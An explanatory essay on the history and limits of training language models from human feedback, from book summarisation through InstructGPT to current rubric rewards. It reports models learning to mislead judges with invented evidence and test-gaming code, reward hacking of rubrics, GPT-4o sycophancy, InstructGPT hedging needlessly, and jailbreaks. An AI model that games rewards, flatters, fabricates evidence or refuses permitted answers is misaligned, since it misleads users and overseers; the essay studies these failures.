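For the final test, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, which were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the other's summary and the models' summaries from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better.

On average, summaries from the best model, which had 175 billion parameters, were much worse than people's. Just over 5% of them scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes a 6 as similar to the average human summary. There were three summaries per book and 120 in all, so 5% is about six summaries. The paper's abstract reports matching human quality for about 5% of books, but the results section counts summaries.

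Reinforcement learning clearly improved on the supervised baseline at 175 billion parameters, and improved on it less at 6 billion. Training on all levels was no better than stopping after the first part of each book, and the last 175-billion-parameter model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain this and did not rule out a bug. Noisy labels may be one cause, since labellers agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were incoherent.

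The project also tested training on a mixture of written summaries and comparisons against training on written summaries alone, with the same trained labellers producing both kinds of data. OpenAI could not afford this test in 2020, when the supervised models had learned from Reddit users' own summaries. On single sections, with the smaller model, 5,000 written summaries plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 10,000 written summaries. With twice as much data, the mixture was clearly better than 20,000 written summaries. Labellers also needed less time for a comparison, 1.8 minutes against 6.5 for writing a summary. So comparisons had an advantage of their own, at least once the model had learned the basics from good examples.

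### Two benchmarks

BookSum is a collection of books with human-written summaries. Wu's best model scored 43.2 on it by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words match the reference summary. The best earlier system, which had trained on the collection, scored 39.5. A program that could see the reference summary and pick the book's best-matching sentences scored 46.6. On BERTScore, which compares the texts with a language model instead of matching words, the large models scored higher than that program. For this test, the researchers joined the summaries from the level below the top and used those, because the final summaries were much shorter than the references.

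NarrativeQA tests whether a system can answer questions about books and film scripts. A separate question-answering model, given the summaries instead of the books, scored 21.6 on ROUGE-L, compared with 32.0 for the best earlier system. OpenAI corrected its claim about this benchmark after learning of that system.

Both tests have the problem that GPT-3 may have learned about the books in training. Without any summary, the largest GPT-3 model answered the NarrativeQA questions about as well as the best earlier system. When the researchers renamed many of the characters in a Harry Potter book, the summariser still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. The ratings for the 40 new books are therefore better evidence of how well the method works.

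### Where the summaries went wrong

Many of the summaries read like lists of events. Labellers most often complained that the model confused characters and attributed actions to the wrong ones. It also left out important facts, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president. The model gave too much space to the beginning of a book and handled flashbacks badly. The six non-fiction books were easier, and all were among the 11 books whose summaries had the highest average ratings.

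Some of these faults come from splitting the book. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote "her hand in marriage". In a mystery, a summary may leave out a detail that seems minor until the last chapter explains it. A slow build-up of resentment may not appear in any section's summary, because no single sign of it is important enough. More labels at the top level could not restore these details, because neither the model nor the labeller sees them there.

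Mistakes also accumulated. Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than summaries at any single level, which is what the 2018 proposal had worried about.

### Does training on approval produce work that only looks right?

In 2017 a robot gripper fooled labellers, and in 2019 some labellers may have rewarded copied sentences because such sentences were quick to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a model's errors harder for people to notice.

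In their reading task, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO on one of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of such arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' replies. In a programming task, a different model wrote short programs. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model for this task, so they gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 if it didn't. In a pilot study, human judges had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

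People then judged 250 outputs from before and after training on each task, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five readers had three minutes per question, and ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it. They earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
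| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers hardly became more accurate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points in the Chatbot Arena run.

After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the judge cited them as the reason for agreeing. One of its wrong programs passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them, but its clearer layout made the fault easy to find. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not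 putting in less effort. When the researchers trained on the true answers instead, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards had caused the misleading behavior.

However, the judges had little time to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take perhaps 15 minutes each. Even before the model was trained, the judges did only a little better than chance. The model was at a disadvantage too. Llama 2 can read only 4,096 tokens, so the average passage would not fit, and the paper lists the question and answer options as training inputs, but not the passage. A model that can't see the evidence can improve little except its persuasiveness. It may have seen part of the text, since some of its arguments quote the passage.

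Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. They think the bugs made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They still accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. The numbers in the table are therefore weak evidence about how strong the effect is in normal training, though one corrected experiment doesn't show whether the results of the others hold.

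Two other papers support Wen's findings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of its answers, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses theoretically how preference data can lead a reward model to favour answers that agree with the user.

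### Judges with help

The usual answer to this problem is to give people help with judging. In the book project, people made judgements more than 50 times faster when they read model-written summaries instead of the book. But this speedup doesn't show that their judgements were as accurate as those of someone who had read the book.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports that debate improved people's accuracy on questions from the reading dataset Wen used. Two models that could see the passage argued for opposite answers, and a person who could not see it picked one. These judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the passage nor a debate. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, probably because a debater could win by exposing the other's false arguments.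 A program also marked which quotations came from the passage, which makes invented evidence much less useful.

The format seems to matter, because Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found in 2022 that a two-turn debate did not help people with hard reading questions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies debate to training in which a model gives the feedback, so it doesn't test whether people judge better. Wen and colleagues object that most research on helping judges has not tested its methods on the subtle, misleading errors that people most need help to catch.

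## From summaries to assistants, and the dispute over safety

In early 2022, OpenAI applied the method to instructions of almost any kind. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, led to ChatGPT, which the company released that November. Their success started an argument about whether the early experiments had made AI safer or mainly easier to sell.

### What InstructGPT kept and what it added

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, kept the 2020 sequence of supervised baseline, reward model and PPO with a KL penalty. They again worked closely with their labellers, about 40 contractors. The table shows the main differences from the 2020 work.

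| | Reddit summaries (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Reddit posts | Instructions from customers and labellers |
| Supervised examples | Summaries by Reddit users | Labellers' own answers, for about 13,000 prompts |
| Human judgements | Choices between two summaries | Rankings of four to nine answers, for about 33,000 prompts |
| Largest policy | 6.7 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
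| Training objective | Reward minus KL penalty | The same, plus a pretraining term |

Labellers had to write the first prompts, because customers rarely typed instructions into the original GPT-3, which only continued text. Once an early InstructGPT was available on OpenAI's website, customers supplied most of the prompts. About 46% of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing such as a story, 11% asked for ideas, and only 4% asked for a summary.

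Ranking several answers produces more comparisons from each prompt a labeller reads. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. But pairs from the same prompt share answers, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent examples, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

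The pretraining term dealt with a side effect. After ordinary PPO, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax" and worry that it would tempt developers to use untuned models. Their new objective was

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining data}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

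Here $R$ is the penalised reward from the summary experiments. The second term rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text $z$ well, and $\kappa$ sets its strength. Adding this term recovered much of the lost performance, though the models still lagged behind GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. A stronger KL penalty worked less well because it lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the reading scores. This is presumably because the penalty applies only to the answers the policy writes and doesn't directly protect its other abilities.

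### A small tuned model against a large untuned one

In the best-known result, labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain it.

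GPT-3 was a weak baseline, since nobody had trained it to follow instructions. The 175-billion-parameter supervised baseline is a better test of what the labellers' rankings added, and InstructGPT beat it 73% of the time. InstructGPT still had the benefit of more labelling effort, because it was trained on the rankings as well as the baseline's demonstrations. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, so the result does not depend on the first group's personal taste.

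The gains in safety were uneven. In tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but about as many without that request. When asked for toxic text, it gave much more toxic answers than GPT-3 did. Two tests of social bias showed no improvement. In training, the labellers had put helpfulness first, even when a request was potentially harmful.

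The model also hedged needlessly. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspect it did this because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. They accept that they trained the model to fit the preferences of a particular group, namely the labellers, themselves and OpenAI's early customers. The first people on the waiting list for access were OpenAI employees.

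### Learned preferences in current training

Rewards learned from preferences are now one training signal among several. Developers use programs to check whether answers are right where they can, mostly in mathematics and coding. For other tasks, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the Chinese company's latest series of models, describes dropping the usual reward model trained on many human labels. Instead, the model being trained grades answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and reinforcement learning improves its grading with only a small set of human annotations. Anthropic says in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that its later training aims for behaviour that fits the values in a written constitution, and it still pays crowd workers for "preference selection". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the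 training summary for the next version. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it fine-tunes on ideal answers from people or models and then uses rewards "from a variety of sources". It also describes the behaviour it wants in its public Model Spec. None of these accounts gives the weight of each signal.

### Why Christiano did the early work

Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, explained why he had worked on the method from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest workable way to align AI was to have people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, judge what a system does and train it towards actions they rate highly. He also expected simple versions to run into serious trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it.

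Christiano was already interested in remedies such as iterated amplification, all of which depended on training with human judgements. But most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training on such expensive data was impractical. The early experiments were meant to show that it could be done. He had considered using only synthetic feedback, until his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would make the demonstration more convincing.

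He believes the work fixed basic faults found throughout pretrained models and gave researchers real systems in which to look for the failures they had predicted. The second claim is well supported. Researchers found the fake grasp, the reward pits and the "pls halp" summaries by running the method, and the book project reused the method on work that people could not easily check.

### Objections that experiments can test

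Some critics think the method hides faults without removing them, because it trains a model to avoid behaviour that looks bad and leaves bad behaviour that looks fine. InstructGPT partly fits this description, since it still readily wrote toxic text when asked. Later models tuned with human feedback were also vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.

Christiano replies that researchers can still study models trained without the method. They can also deliberately train a model on the verdicts of weak judges and have stronger judges check the results, which gives realistic examples of the problem. This answers the worry that the faults become impossible to study, but it does not help a company that has only one set of judges and takes their approval as proof.

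An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model in April 2025 shows how approval can mislead. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the updated model became flattering and insincere. OpenAI said the change had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Ryan Lowe, who had led the InstructGPT team with Jan Leike, called any use of thumbs-up data risky, according to *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*. A user's quick reaction differs from a trained labeller's comparison, so the episode is mainly evidence against collecting approval carelessly.

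Another objection is that the method fails once people can't judge the work. Christiano agrees that this may happen, which is why he wanted the remedies, but he disputes the timing. In 2023 he thought that most arguments for disaster apply only to systems beyond human level, and that nobody knew how far beyond. But people's judgment can fail much earlier. In a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries of short passages. The experiments on misled judges also suggest this, though bugs may explain the most striking of them.

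Some commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* also argued that reinforcement learning is less safe than imitation, because a model that pursues a reward can move much further from what people might write than one that only predicts human text. Christiano doubts that this holds when the two models are equally useful, and points out that supervised fine-tuning causes most of the changes his critics describe. Nobody in the exchange had measurements to settle this, but researchers could train both kinds of model until they are equally useful and compare their failures.

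### A list of limits, and what has changed

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) list 23 problems. They class 13 as tractable and ten as fundamental, meaning that fully solving those ten would require a method that is no longer RLHF, though they acknowledge that the boundary is not sharp. They class the fake grasp of 2017 as tractable because it came from the limits of what labellers could see. Two of the fundamental problems are that people judge difficult tasks badly even with full information, and that people can be misled.

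Researchers have made progress on several of the tractable problems. In 2023, they usually tested a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people to judge the results, which was slow and mixed up two sources of error. Benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 (2025) and, for long research reports, *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) now test reward models directly. Simpler algorithms have also made reinforcement learning easier to run.

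Newer methods have mostly shifted the fundamental problems rather than solved them. Automatic checks avoid human misjudgement, but they don't cover open-ended tasks. Rubrics do, and people can read their criteria. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on preferences can, by contrast, be opaque. But rubrics may still depend on human preferences. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), pairwise comparisons train both the model that writes the rubric and the model that applies it.

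A policy can exploit a rubric too. In one experiment from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. The disagreement remained when a stronger model checked the criteria. The policy had apparently learned to satisfy the rubric without writing better answers.

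Casper and colleagues also consider it a fundamental mistake to fit one reward function to a diverse society, and the proof by Siththaranjan's group about labellers who disagree supports this view. Casper's group advises developers to combine safeguards that fail in different ways, but warns that this is difficult because many of the problems affect machine learning in general and could defeat several safeguards at once.

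### What would have happened otherwise

The charge that the early work sped up commercial AI is harder to test. A critic commenting on Christiano's essay argued that human feedback was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion in extra investment in AI. Christiano thought the chat format, easy access and a better underlying model mattered more, and that training on good example conversations would have had much the same effect.

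There is some evidence on the part of this dispute that concerns training methods. Christiano cited two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and judged the difference between them real but modest. Only the second was trained with PPO against a reward model, but the first was trained on model outputs that human reviewers rated highest, so it also depended on human feedback. Comparing them therefore tests the value of reinforcement learning better than the value of human judgements, and the models may also have had different training data. InstructGPT's 73% win rate over its supervised baseline suggests a larger benefit.

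The critic later cited the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, in early 2023 as an apparent example of what happens without the method. But an outsider had only guessed that Microsoft hadn't used it, and another commenter blamed poor supervised training.

Measuring the method's value, even perfectly, would not show how much sooner it arrived because of Christiano's group. An extra $10 billion is 2% to 5% of total AI investment in 2023, which was $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought forward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work) by one to four weeks. The critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks, partly because the release set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano put the effect of his own work at a few days, which he called a wild guess.

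He also argued that if the method had been held back, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and change would then have been faster and more abrupt. A commenter replied that this would be no problem if everyone then chose not to rush ahead. That would have required rival companies to cooperate, and experiments on language models cannot show whether they would have.

If somebody else would soon have developed the method, the work did less harm, but also less good. Another commenter concluded that the work was neutral if others would have done it anyway, and harmful if they wouldn't. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and in a different way matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the good. This is reasonable, but his case then depends on what safety researchers did with the extra time.

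He had expected debate and splitting hard questions into smaller ones to start working with Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and concedes that he was off by a factor of about 100 in model size. Most of the follow-up research did not work well on GPT-3, so researchers could have waited for stronger models and worked on something else in the meantime. He considers this the most compelling argument against the work's impact.
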